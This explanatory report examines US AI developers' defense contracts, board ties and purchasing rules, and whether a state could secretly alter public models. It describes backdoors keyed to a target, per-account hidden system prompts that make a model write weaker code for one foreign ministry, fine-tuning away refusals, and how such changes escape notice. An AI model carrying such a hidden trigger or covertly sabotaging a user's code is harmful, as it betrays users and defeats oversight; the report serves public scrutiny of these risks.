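# National security ties of US frontier AI developers and the question of state influence over their models

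## What would state influence on an AI model look like?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from vast collections of text to answer questions, write documents and software, and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Four American companies make several of the best known. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, built a following with Llama, a family of models that anyone can download. All four have ties to the US defense and intelligence agencies. Companies sell models to the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) and to intelligence agencies, some employ former security officials or seat them on their boards, and some let government testers try a model before its public release.

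Aircraft makers have had such ties for decades, but they don't sell fighter jets to the general public. An AI developer may supply closely related models to the Pentagon and to a foreign civil servant, and neither can tell from the finished product everything the developer put into it. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* reports that a government lawyer made much the same point in a California courtroom in 2026, arguing that an advanced model is a black box, unlike a shipment of rifles that a buyer can take apart and check. He was worried about what the developer might do to the government, but the same opacity might make a foreign user worry about what the government could have the developer do.

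### Where a model's behavior can be changed

A model's behavior depends first on its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer runs enormous amounts of text and computer code through the model. Much of that material comes from the public web, so outsiders can affect it, though not with much precision. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI systems, that someone who plants text online cannot control whether it passes the developer's filters, enters the training set or has the intended effect.

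States already influence models at this stage, apparently without trying to. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say by shaping the web* reports that researchers from five American universities tested models in the languages of 37 countries and found traces of state media control in the answers. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes an experiment in which the same researchers asked a downloadable model, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy. The model answered yes at first, but no after they trained it further on text that the Chinese state had coordinated. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* reports that the researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

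After pre-training, the developer post-trains the model on smaller, chosen sets of examples and rewards some answers over others. This teaches the model to follow instructions, adopt a particular manner and refuse certain requests. Most post-training data is private, so an attacker usually needs someone inside the company. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less carefully than data from the web.

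Safeguards limit what a model will do. They consist of trained refusals, which are part of the model's weights, and filters, classifiers and monitoring, which run alongside the model. A classifier, for instance, is a separate program that scores a request or reply for danger, and its operator can loosen or tighten it without retraining anything. The system prompt is even easier to change. It is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, often hidden from the user.

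A state could also influence a model at the last stage, through the servers that run it. Whoever runs the servers chooses which weights to load, which filters to apply and which system prompt to attach, and can choose differently for different customers. Banerjee and Aarne worry in particular about an attacker who trains a doctored model elsewhere and swaps it in for the real one. They propose using a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the weights file that changes if the file does. This only works for people who have the file, which someone using the model through a chat window doesn't.

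*How to Prevent Woke AI* argues that changes made to a model in training are less certain to work than changes made while it is running, but harder to detect and more expensive to undo. A new line in a system prompt, for example, takes effect at once and can be removed the same day, though it may leave a record in the company's logs.

### Who controls each point

Control over these points depends on how the model reaches its users. A hosted model, such as those behind ChatGPT, runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and whoever controls the servers can replace the model without the user doing anything. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. A government-only variant is built for government customers and not sold to the public.

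| Point of change | Government-only variant | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training | Developer, before delivery | Developer, with every new version | Developer until release; then anyone, for their own copy |
| Safeguards outside the weights | Varies with the arrangement | Developer or cloud company | Whoever runs the copy |
| System prompt | Usually the agency or its contractor | Developer, or a business building on the model | Whoever runs the copy |
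| Servers | Agency, contractor or cloud company | Developer or cloud company | Whoever runs the copy |

The government-only column covers the models introduced in Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). Anthropic built them using feedback from government customers. They refuse less when handling classified material, and only people working in classified environments can use them. The Pentagon gets the models through other companies' platforms, and Anthropic names the data-analysis firm Palantir as one of its partners on classified networks.

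Anthropic has little to do with these models after delivery. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit over the Pentagon's attempt to exclude the company as a security risk. The court found that once Anthropic hands over the model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself, and to update it Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before they approve it for use. The public Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic cannot read these scores, and they cannot affect what the model does.

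By contrast, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment for classified work, behind a "safety stack" (its name for its safeguards) that OpenAI runs and updates, with its own security-cleared staff involved. By this description, the Pentagon's version is more like a hosted model, and OpenAI can still alter part of it after delivery. So "the government's copy" may mean a model the developer can't change in one company's case and a service the developer manages in another's. In either case, control over the government's copy does not by itself give anyone control over the public's.

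### Influence over use, safeguards, release and behavior

Public debate about AI and the state often conflates several kinds of influence. The most prominent dispute of 2026 was about how the government may *use* a model. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept an "all lawful uses" term, a contract clause that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, regardless of the developer's own policy. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. These were written commitments, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Dropping them would not have changed the model's weights or the answers it gave other users.

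Influence over *safeguards* goes further, because it changes which requests a model will carry out. But when a developer loosens a filter for one agency, the filter stays in place for everyone else unless the developer decides otherwise.

The state can also affect when a model is released and who may have it. Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its public release, gives officials an early look. The US testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Export controls are a blunter tool, and the US government temporarily placed them on Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, as Fried recounts in *Who Governs the Machine*. A delay or ban affects a model's behavior only if the developer changes the model to get the restriction lifted, and such changes are harder to see from outside.

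Some state influence on a model's behavior is open. Claude Gov is one example of an agency asking for a different model and getting it. In another case, in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, and the court saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Nothing about this was sinister, but it suggests that a developer can fit a commercial model to one customer's needs without other customers noticing.

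A covert modification is a change made for a state and concealed from the model's users. It may be a general slant or a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A compelled modification, which a developer makes because a state orders it or threatens penalties, is also covert if it is kept secret from users. In the best-known case so far of officials suspecting hidden changes in an American model, they suspected the developer rather than a state. Under Secretary of War Emil Michael warned in a March 2026 memorandum that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors." The California court found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic would use them, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. A federal appeals court in Washington nonetheless upheld a parallel exclusion of the company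 that September, holding that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

### What a channel for changing a public model requires

A contract, a board seat or a testing agreement would have to meet four conditions before a state could use it to secretly change a model that the public uses.

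To influence a model, a state agency would need access to a point where the model can be changed: the data, the weights, the safeguards, the system prompt or the servers. Permission to use or test a finished model does not provide this access. The agency would also need leverage over the people who control that point, through money, law, threats or loyalty. Such leverage exists. In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to exclude Anthropic from defense work and to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, although he wanted a contract term rather than a different model. Leverage over a single employee might also be enough. Banerjee and Aarne consider executives a special risk because they can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business.

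Secrecy is harder to judge because the change must go unnoticed by the model's users, and the company's own staff must either miss it or keep quiet about it. A general political slant is fairly easy to find by asking a model the same sensitive questions many times, but a backdoor can stay dormant through such tests. A government can do without secrecy if it gives its order in public, but that warns the users. The remaining condition is reach, which means the change must be in the version of the model that the target uses.

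One tie need not supply all of this. A contract might provide the leverage and a friendly executive the access.

### One foreign ministry, three kinds of model

Suppose a US agency wants a model to write subtly less secure code for one foreign ministry. The ministry's programmers would get login checks that fail in rare cases, or code that stores passwords insecurely, while everyone else would get the model's usual code.

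Something close to this has happened, probably by accident. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, 50 coding tasks, varying only an irrelevant phrase in the system prompt about who the code was for. With no such phrase, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this on purpose. It guessed that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line had taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association had affected the code it wrote.

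A rise of that size would be easy to miss within a single project. A ministry would have to grade about 400 programs written with the trigger and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise by ordinary statistical standards. To run this test, it would first have to suspect what the trigger was.

The agency's plan fails with a government-only variant because the ministry never uses that model. As the customer, the agency can openly ask for changes and has plenty of leverage, but the developer would have to carry those changes back into the public model for them to reach the ministry. Changes to the government's version don't obviously carry over to the public one, and in the known case the public model came first. *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* summarizes sworn testimony that Anthropic took Claude Sonnet, one of its regular models, and trained it further for classified work.

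If the ministry uses a hosted model, the agency could influence it in two ways. The developer could train a backdoor into the weights, triggered by the ministry's name or some habit of its programmers, but every customer would be using those weights and any of them might stumble on the trigger. Alternatively, the people running the servers could single out the ministry's account and add a hidden instruction to its requests or send them to a different model. Other customers would be unaffected, and the ministry would see only the replies, with no file to inspect. This second method seems the most practical of all, provided that the agency can get the people who run the service to cooperate and keep quiet. It is harder if the ministry uses another firm's coding tool, because its requests may then arrive under that firm's account, mixed with those of the firm's other customers.

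With an open-weight model, the agency has only one chance to act, before release. Once the ministry has downloaded the weights, it can keep them, fingerprint them, retrain them and run them on machines with no connection to the developer. The agency can't repair a faulty trigger or withdraw one that has begun to attract attention, and anyone can examine the weights for it. CrowdStrike's researchers ran the raw DeepSeek weights themselves, and the model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. This showed that the refusals came from the weights and not from a filter on DeepSeek's servers. Having the weights doesn't guarantee that the ministry will find what is hidden in them, however. A ministry that rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, as many organizations do to avoid buying the hardware, also loses most of this protection,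 because the hosting company decides what runs.

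## What do the defense contracts let the government change?

US defense agencies mostly buy AI models that the developers also sell to the public, sometimes in an adapted version. In June 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI. Agreements with the same ceiling followed a month later with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), wanted the companies' technology and talent for "agentic" work, in which a model carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* points out that the money was going to widely available commercial technology, not custom military research. Because the companies sell much the same product to the military and to other customers, a clause in a military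 contract could affect those customers too.

### What the agencies receive

Pentagon staff can use commercial models through GenAI.mil, a website that opened in December 2025 for sensitive but unclassified work. More than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months, according to the Department of War's press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (May 1, 2026). The site offered Google's Gemini well before it added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

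For a while, Claude was the only one of the four companies' models in use on classified networks. It got there through Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). OpenAI and xAI made agreements for classified work in February 2026, and Google followed in April. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. These agreements cover networks that hold information up to top secret. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight were already authorized to run on those networks. Reflection, a startup, had not yet released any model to the public, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a July letter to Hegseth.

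Anthropic is missing from the list because it refused the Pentagon's terms. On September 10, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Claude Gov to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

In November 2024, Meta announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, making an exception to its ban on military uses. Agencies could download the model for free.

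| Developer | 2025 Pentagon agreement | Route to classified work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $200 million | Cloud service run by OpenAI, agreed February 2026 | In military use; also on GenAI.mil |
| Google | Up to $200 million | Contract amendment, April 2026 | One of the eight companies; also on GenAI.mil |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Up to $200 million | Agreement of February 2026 | In military use; also on GenAI.mil |
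| Anthropic | Up to $200 million | Claude Gov, through Palantir and cloud companies | Almost entirely replaced at the Pentagon |
| Meta | None | Agencies or contractors run their own copies of Llama | Not one of the eight companies |

### How much leverage the money buys

The sums are small for most of these companies. OpenAI's agreement runs for two years, so the Pentagon would pay about $100 million a year if it spent up to the ceiling. That is at most about 1% of OpenAI's revenue, which Breaking Defense put at $10 billion a year in June 2025. It is about 0.03% of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which reported about $350 billion for 2024. The money would have meant more to xAI, which was a much smaller business in 2025. The four agreements add up to $800 million only if the Pentagon takes up every option, which it did not promise to do.

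A company caught altering its public model for an intelligence agency could lose customers, especially abroad, who are worth many times more than its defense contract. OpenAI and Google seem unlikely to take that risk to keep the contract.

But the Pentagon has more leverage than the price of the contract suggests. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle share a separate Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, and SpaceX launches military satellites. The Pentagon can also punish a supplier by steering other defense contractors away from its products, as it tried to do with Anthropic. It has also been making each supplier easier to replace. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, and Warren cites a press report that officials hoped the May deals would push Anthropic to give way. The Pentagon has not published prices for the classified deals, so outsiders can't tell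 how much larger the direct payments have become.

### What "all lawful uses" covers

The "all lawful uses" term in these deals goes back to a memorandum that Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026. He gave the department 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). He also told it to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The May agreements are for "lawful operational use."

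The term determines who decides which uses are acceptable. A developer's usage policy can forbid uses that the law allows, and critics worry about those uses. For example, legal experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that US agencies may lawfully buy data about Americans from commercial brokers and have a model analyze it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* infers that the government considers domestic mass surveillance legal in some cases. Albergotti (2026) reports in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept a deal on these terms for GenAI.mil, and that the term left the company unable to restrict uses on moral or technical grounds.

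None of this changes the model itself, so an officer who may use ChatGPT for any lawful purpose can still get a refusal. But such refusals give the officer's superiors a reason to ask for a model that refuses less. Hegseth was already objecting to restrictive models in January, when he said in a speech quoted on LexBlog, "We will not employ AI models that won’t allow you to fight wars."

Another part of the January memorandum has attracted less attention but may matter more for the public model. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for future purchases. Pentagon staff had reason to want faster access. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems.

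The thirty-day deadline leaves little time to build and test a heavily customized model. A developer could keep the military version close to the public one and make the military's changes in the system prompt and filters, which would leave the public model unchanged. Or it could save time by training what the Pentagon wants into the main model before release, which would give all users the same changes. The deadline gives developers some incentive to choose the second option, but no public evidence shows that any of them has.

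### What OpenAI and Google promised about their safeguards

OpenAI and Google both accepted lawful-use terms, but they seem to have promised different things about their safeguards. Under the terms OpenAI published on February 28, 2026, the company keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. It also agreed not to supply models without safety training. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones, so the company can check for forbidden uses itself. OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

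This wording gives the Pentagon no right to demand weaker safeguards, even in the version it uses. OpenAI has discretion over the safeguards, so it may still agree to weaken them. The published terms give the Pentagon no say over the public version of ChatGPT.

On March 2 OpenAI announced additions to the contract, mostly about surveillance of Americans. It also reported that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it might well want a foreign ministry's coding assistant to write weak code. But OpenAI gave this assurance in its own words, and it does not appear in the two clauses the company quoted from the amended contract. The assurance also covers only use of the services, and an agency that wanted the public model changed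 would not need to be a customer.

Google's terms are known only from press reports about a classified contract. The Information, a technology news site, first reported them in late April 2026, citing one anonymous source, and Reuters could not verify the report. According to the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, Google must help adjust its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request. Both parties agree that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the US, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human control. But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a source who confirmed the "all lawful use" deal, but it relies on The Information for the duty to adjust safeguards.

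Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that Google must remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He found no such duty in OpenAI's terms, but said that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other parts might undermine its assurances. The May agreements make the comparison even less certain. Warren asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's February terms still applied and whether all eight companies had the same terms.

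The phrase "safety settings" suggests that Google's duty doesn't extend to the public Gemini. Google already lets ordinary business customers choose how strictly Gemini's filters block categories such as harassment or dangerous content, and the Pentagon may just have obtained the right to settings that other customers can't use. If Gemini had been trained to refuse something the Pentagon wanted, no filter setting would remove that refusal, and Google would have to train a separate version. Google would have no obvious reason to release that version to the public, and the reported wording doesn't require it to.

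Many Google employees nevertheless objected to the deal. More than 560 published a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, and news of the deal broke the next day, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. A similar protest in 2018 had ended Google's part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, but this time the company did not give way. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, left after spending two months trying to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he complains that nobody at Google evaluated the framework he had proposed for such contracts. A Google director quit over the Pentagon contracts in June, according to Collins (2026), in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. In October, the research engineer Sofia Liguori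 also resigned, telling her colleagues in a farewell letter to "stay human." She had joined to work on electrical grids, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

Staff opposition offers some protection against a secret change to a model, provided that staff find out about it. People who resign over a contract would presumably object to such a change, so a company planning one would have to hide it from them. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues still didn't know about the Pentagon deal because Google had never clearly told them. A former employee said that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protest.

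### Refining the models and reducing refusals

All four 2025 agreements provide for the companies and the Pentagon to share information, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The article draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. The Pentagon may give the companies test data for military tasks and briefings on its missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies." It hoped the exchange would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

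The quoted language does not limit the refinement to a government copy. Suppose the Pentagon gives a developer test questions about analyzing intelligence reports. The model does badly, so the developer's engineers add more material of that kind to the training of their next general model. The public model would then be slightly better at intelligence analysis because the Pentagon wanted it to be, and users would not know why. This would be state influence on a released model, but a mild form, since customers with unusual needs shape commercial software all the time. It also seems more likely than anything more sinister, because the developer would not have to maintain a separate product. The papers do not show that this has happened, and the Pentagon hoped for "refinement" but did not get a right to specify how a model behaves.

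One document did ask for particular behavior. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003 called for models with "minimal refusal rates." Another document shows OpenAI and the government agreeing to a version with that number on February 6, 2026. OpenAI insists that the released text was an early draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon took it out. The evidence on this is a mess. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received bears a draft mark. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version and then, hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, withdrew the confirmation. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.)

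Either way, the Pentagon wanted the version of the model it was buying to behave differently. A model that seldom refuses military officers would be a liability if released to the public, because it would also help criminals. OpenAI would have good reason to keep such a version separate from the public one. The episode also suggests that officials who want different behavior can simply ask for it in a contract, at least when the model is for their own use.

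The agreement that OpenAI signed on February 27 has a clause about embedding OpenAI engineers with military units, including combatant commands, to help staff use the system. The engineers might bring requests and complaints back to OpenAI, although the clause gives the military no authority over what they do there. The agreement also has a section headed "System Oversight," which the government blacked out completely. The Intercept found no such section in Google's or xAI's papers, but it was still waiting for their agreements on classified work, which might contain one.

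### Purchasing rules for how a model answers

The government also openly uses its buying power to influence what models say. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against "woke AI," telling federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should not favor. Suppliers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke these rules and didn't fix the problem, the supplier may have to pay for the model's removal.

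Trump wrote in the order that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. The order covers only what agencies buy, allows exceptions for national security systems, and lets suppliers comply largely by disclosing information such as system prompts and test results. The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance similarly told agencies to ask suppliers for documents such as usage policies and model descriptions, and to give users a way to report answers that break the rules. Disclosure doesn't itself change a model, but suppliers might change their models if they know a buyer will read the documents.

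The Pentagon went further a month later. In his January memorandum, Hegseth banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He also gave officials 90 days to produce tests of "model objectivity" as another main criterion for purchases, which gives companies that want to sell to the Pentagon a reason to improve their models' scores.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the government, has been writing a standard contract clause for AI. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was to go into every contract for AI capabilities. A June revision added a set of "Unbiased AI Principles," according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. Its requirements extended to companies throughout the supply chain, including developers with no government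 contract of their own. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to both the principles and a possible exclusion of open-source AI.

GSA issued the clause on October 1 for immediate use, ahead of the formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The final version took effect on October 19, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data. It takes precedence over the supplier's own policies and terms of service where they conflict. It also binds subcontractors that design, develop or run the model for the product. It therefore covers a developer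 whose model an agency buys through someone else, but only for work on that product. It does not cover a model that a foreign ministry or a private citizen uses.

The indirect effect could be wider. A developer can satisfy a neutrality rule by giving government customers a different system prompt, which affects no one else. It can also train the model until it passes the government's tests. Because training is expensive and most customers share the same weights, it would probably do this once for everybody, and a purchasing rule that applies to a small part of its sales would then change the answers everyone gets.

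It is hard to tell whether any company has adjusted its public model to win government business. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their public models' political bias in the fall of 2025, a few months after Trump's order. But Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, and private customers dislike slanted answers too. If a company did make such a change, the rule behind it would be public, but the company wouldn't have to tell users which answers had changed, or why.

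### Why an agency needs no permission to alter an open-weight model

Agencies that use Llama don't need contract clauses about filters and refusals, because they or their contractors can download the weights, run them on their own computers and continue the training with examples of their choice. To make the model refuse less, they train it on the kind of requests it used to refuse, each paired with a helpful answer, until it is likely to give such answers. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that just 100 harmful examples were enough to make a Llama 2 chat model comply with most of the harmful requests they tried.

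In November 2024, the contractor Scale AI released Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama that it had trained further on military doctrine and the laws of war. Meta's agreement mattered because its license had ruled out military work, but Meta didn't have to do anything to the model.

The Pentagon has been trying to gain some of this freedom with other systems. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes August 2025 guidance on acquiring the intellectual property rights the department needs to maintain, repair and upgrade the AI systems it buys. But legal rights are of limited use without the weights, and under OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement, OpenAI runs the model. This may be one reason open models appeal to the Pentagon. Michael described them in May as a new effort alongside the proprietary ones.

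Open weights give the government complete control over the model it uses, but almost none over copies that other people already have. An agency's changes to its own copy of Llama, for example, don't affect any other copy. The agency could publish its altered version and pass it off as the original, but a checksum would show that it differs from Meta's file.

### What cleared staff may not disclose

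Public knowledge of these contracts depends on what the parties have chosen or been forced to release. The government blacked out large parts of The Intercept's documents, citing military secrecy and the companies' commercial interests. Warren complained that even Congress had received no details of the classified deals beyond the lawful-use standard. Sometimes the government withdraws records that were already public. Poulson found in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that officials had deleted the entries for roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts. A defense official defended the deletions by citing national security exceptions in federal purchasing rules.

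Secrecy rules also bind people inside the companies. To do classified work, a company needs a facility clearance, which requires it to sign a security agreement with the government and have certain senior managers cleared. Employees who handle the material need personal clearances and must sign a nondisclosure agreement that normally lasts for life. They can lose their clearance and their job for breaking it, and in serious cases can go to prison. They may report wrongdoing through official channels, such as an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but may not tell a journalist, a customer, or a colleague who lacks a clearance or has no need to know.

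A security clearance doesn't oblige an engineer to do whatever an agency asks, and an engineer can refuse to alter a product without disclosing anything. The executive order that governs classification lets officials classify information only if it belongs to the government, is under its control or was produced by or for it, and they may not classify it to conceal a violation of the law. But a change that a developer made at an agency's request might well count as produced for the government. The engineers who knew of the request would then be unable to warn the public about it.

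An agency would find it harder to hide a change to the public model than a change to a government-only variant, which can be kept on classified servers where only cleared people work on it. Many employees without clearances prepare the public model's training data, review its code, test new versions and investigate complaints. They have signed confidentiality agreements with their employer, but breaking those doesn't carry the same penalties as leaking classified information. They may notice something odd without knowing the reason, so the agency would need to give them an innocent explanation or make the change small enough to escape their attention.

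The rules also let a company's board formally exclude some directors from classified information and leave them uncleared, though the chair and the most senior manager normally need clearances. The excluded directors still share responsibility for supervising the company, including work they are not allowed to ask about in detail.

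## What can a former NSA director do on OpenAI's board?

Paul Nakasone, a retired four-star Army general who has spent much of his career on work he can't discuss, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. From May 2018 to February 2024, he ran both the NSA and US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's hacking operations and defends its networks.

OpenAI (2024) presented the appointment as a way to better protect its model weights, the supercomputers that train its models and the data customers entrust to it. It also hoped Nakasone would help it learn how AI could detect attacks on places like hospitals and schools. Fortune (2024) quotes the company's warning about "increasingly sophisticated bad actors." The announcement didn't mention selling to the government, but OpenAI had dropped a blanket ban on military uses from its policies five months earlier, and it signed its first large Pentagon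 agreement a year later.

Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's board is not his main job. Vanderbilt University's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) lists him as founding director of the university's national defense institute, a research professor and an adviser to the chancellor.

OpenAI's *Our structure* listed him as a director in June 2026, and Quartz (2026) did so again in July. Fortune (2025) placed him on the board's Safety and Security Committee in November 2025. Neither he nor OpenAI seems to have announced a departure since, so he probably still holds both seats.

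### The committee's power over releases

The committee began with little power. OpenAI formed it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of its four members (OpenAI, 2024). Nakasone joined a few weeks later. In September 2024 Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI said its leaders would now brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

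When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The Foundation owns about a quarter of the Group but appoints all its directors and can replace them at any time. The committee belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety and security at both.

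The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for certain conditions. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the Delaware attorney general's statement gives the committee the power to stop the release of a new product. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the Group's board. This requirement is meant to give the nonprofit some directors who don't also answer for the business.

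People disagree about how much the conditions changed. Kolter told the Associated Press that they largely confirmed powers the committee already had, including the ability to "request delays" until certain fixes were in place. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee, with control over safety procedures as well as releases. But Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

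Some evidence has since come out in Kolter's favor. In November 2025 he refused to say whether the committee had ever held up a release, but he later testified about this at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, quotes his answers. He said that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back.

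Requesting a delay is weaker than ordering one, and outsiders can't tell which the committee can do because OpenAI has not published the board resolution that defines its power. OpenAI also hasn't explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. As Not For Private Gain points out, the public doesn't know whether the committee reviewed the contract with the Pentagon, which would have been an obvious moment for a former general to give his view or recuse himself.

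### What one director can see and do

As a committee member, Nakasone hears from OpenAI's leaders about a major model before its release. Delaware law also lets a director inspect a company's books and records for purposes reasonably related to the job. That should cover security audits, incident reports and most contracts, but not classified documents he has no clearance or need to see. It would not normally get him a copy of the model's weights, and even with a copy, he would have no way to deploy an altered version.

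Nakasone can also ask questions, and Kolter's testimony suggests that a committee member's questions can sometimes delay a release. But he has only one vote and no veto. The Foundation had eight directors in June 2026 and added two in July and one in September, making eleven if nobody has left. Nine of them can vote on the Group's board. The committee had four members in late 2025 and has since gained a fifth, so when everyone is present, he needs two colleagues to agree with him to get it to act.

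A board acts as a body, so a single director has no authority to tell an engineer to retrain a model, loosen a filter or send one customer's requests to a different server. Even a majority may struggle to enforce its orders. In November 2023, before Nakasone joined, OpenAI's board fired Altman, but he was back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

Informal influence is harder to rule out. An engineer who gets a call from a former head of the NSA may well grant a request that the bylaws don't oblige them to grant. But the engineer would still have to get colleagues to approve a change to the model, or bypass their review, and Nakasone could do little to help with either.

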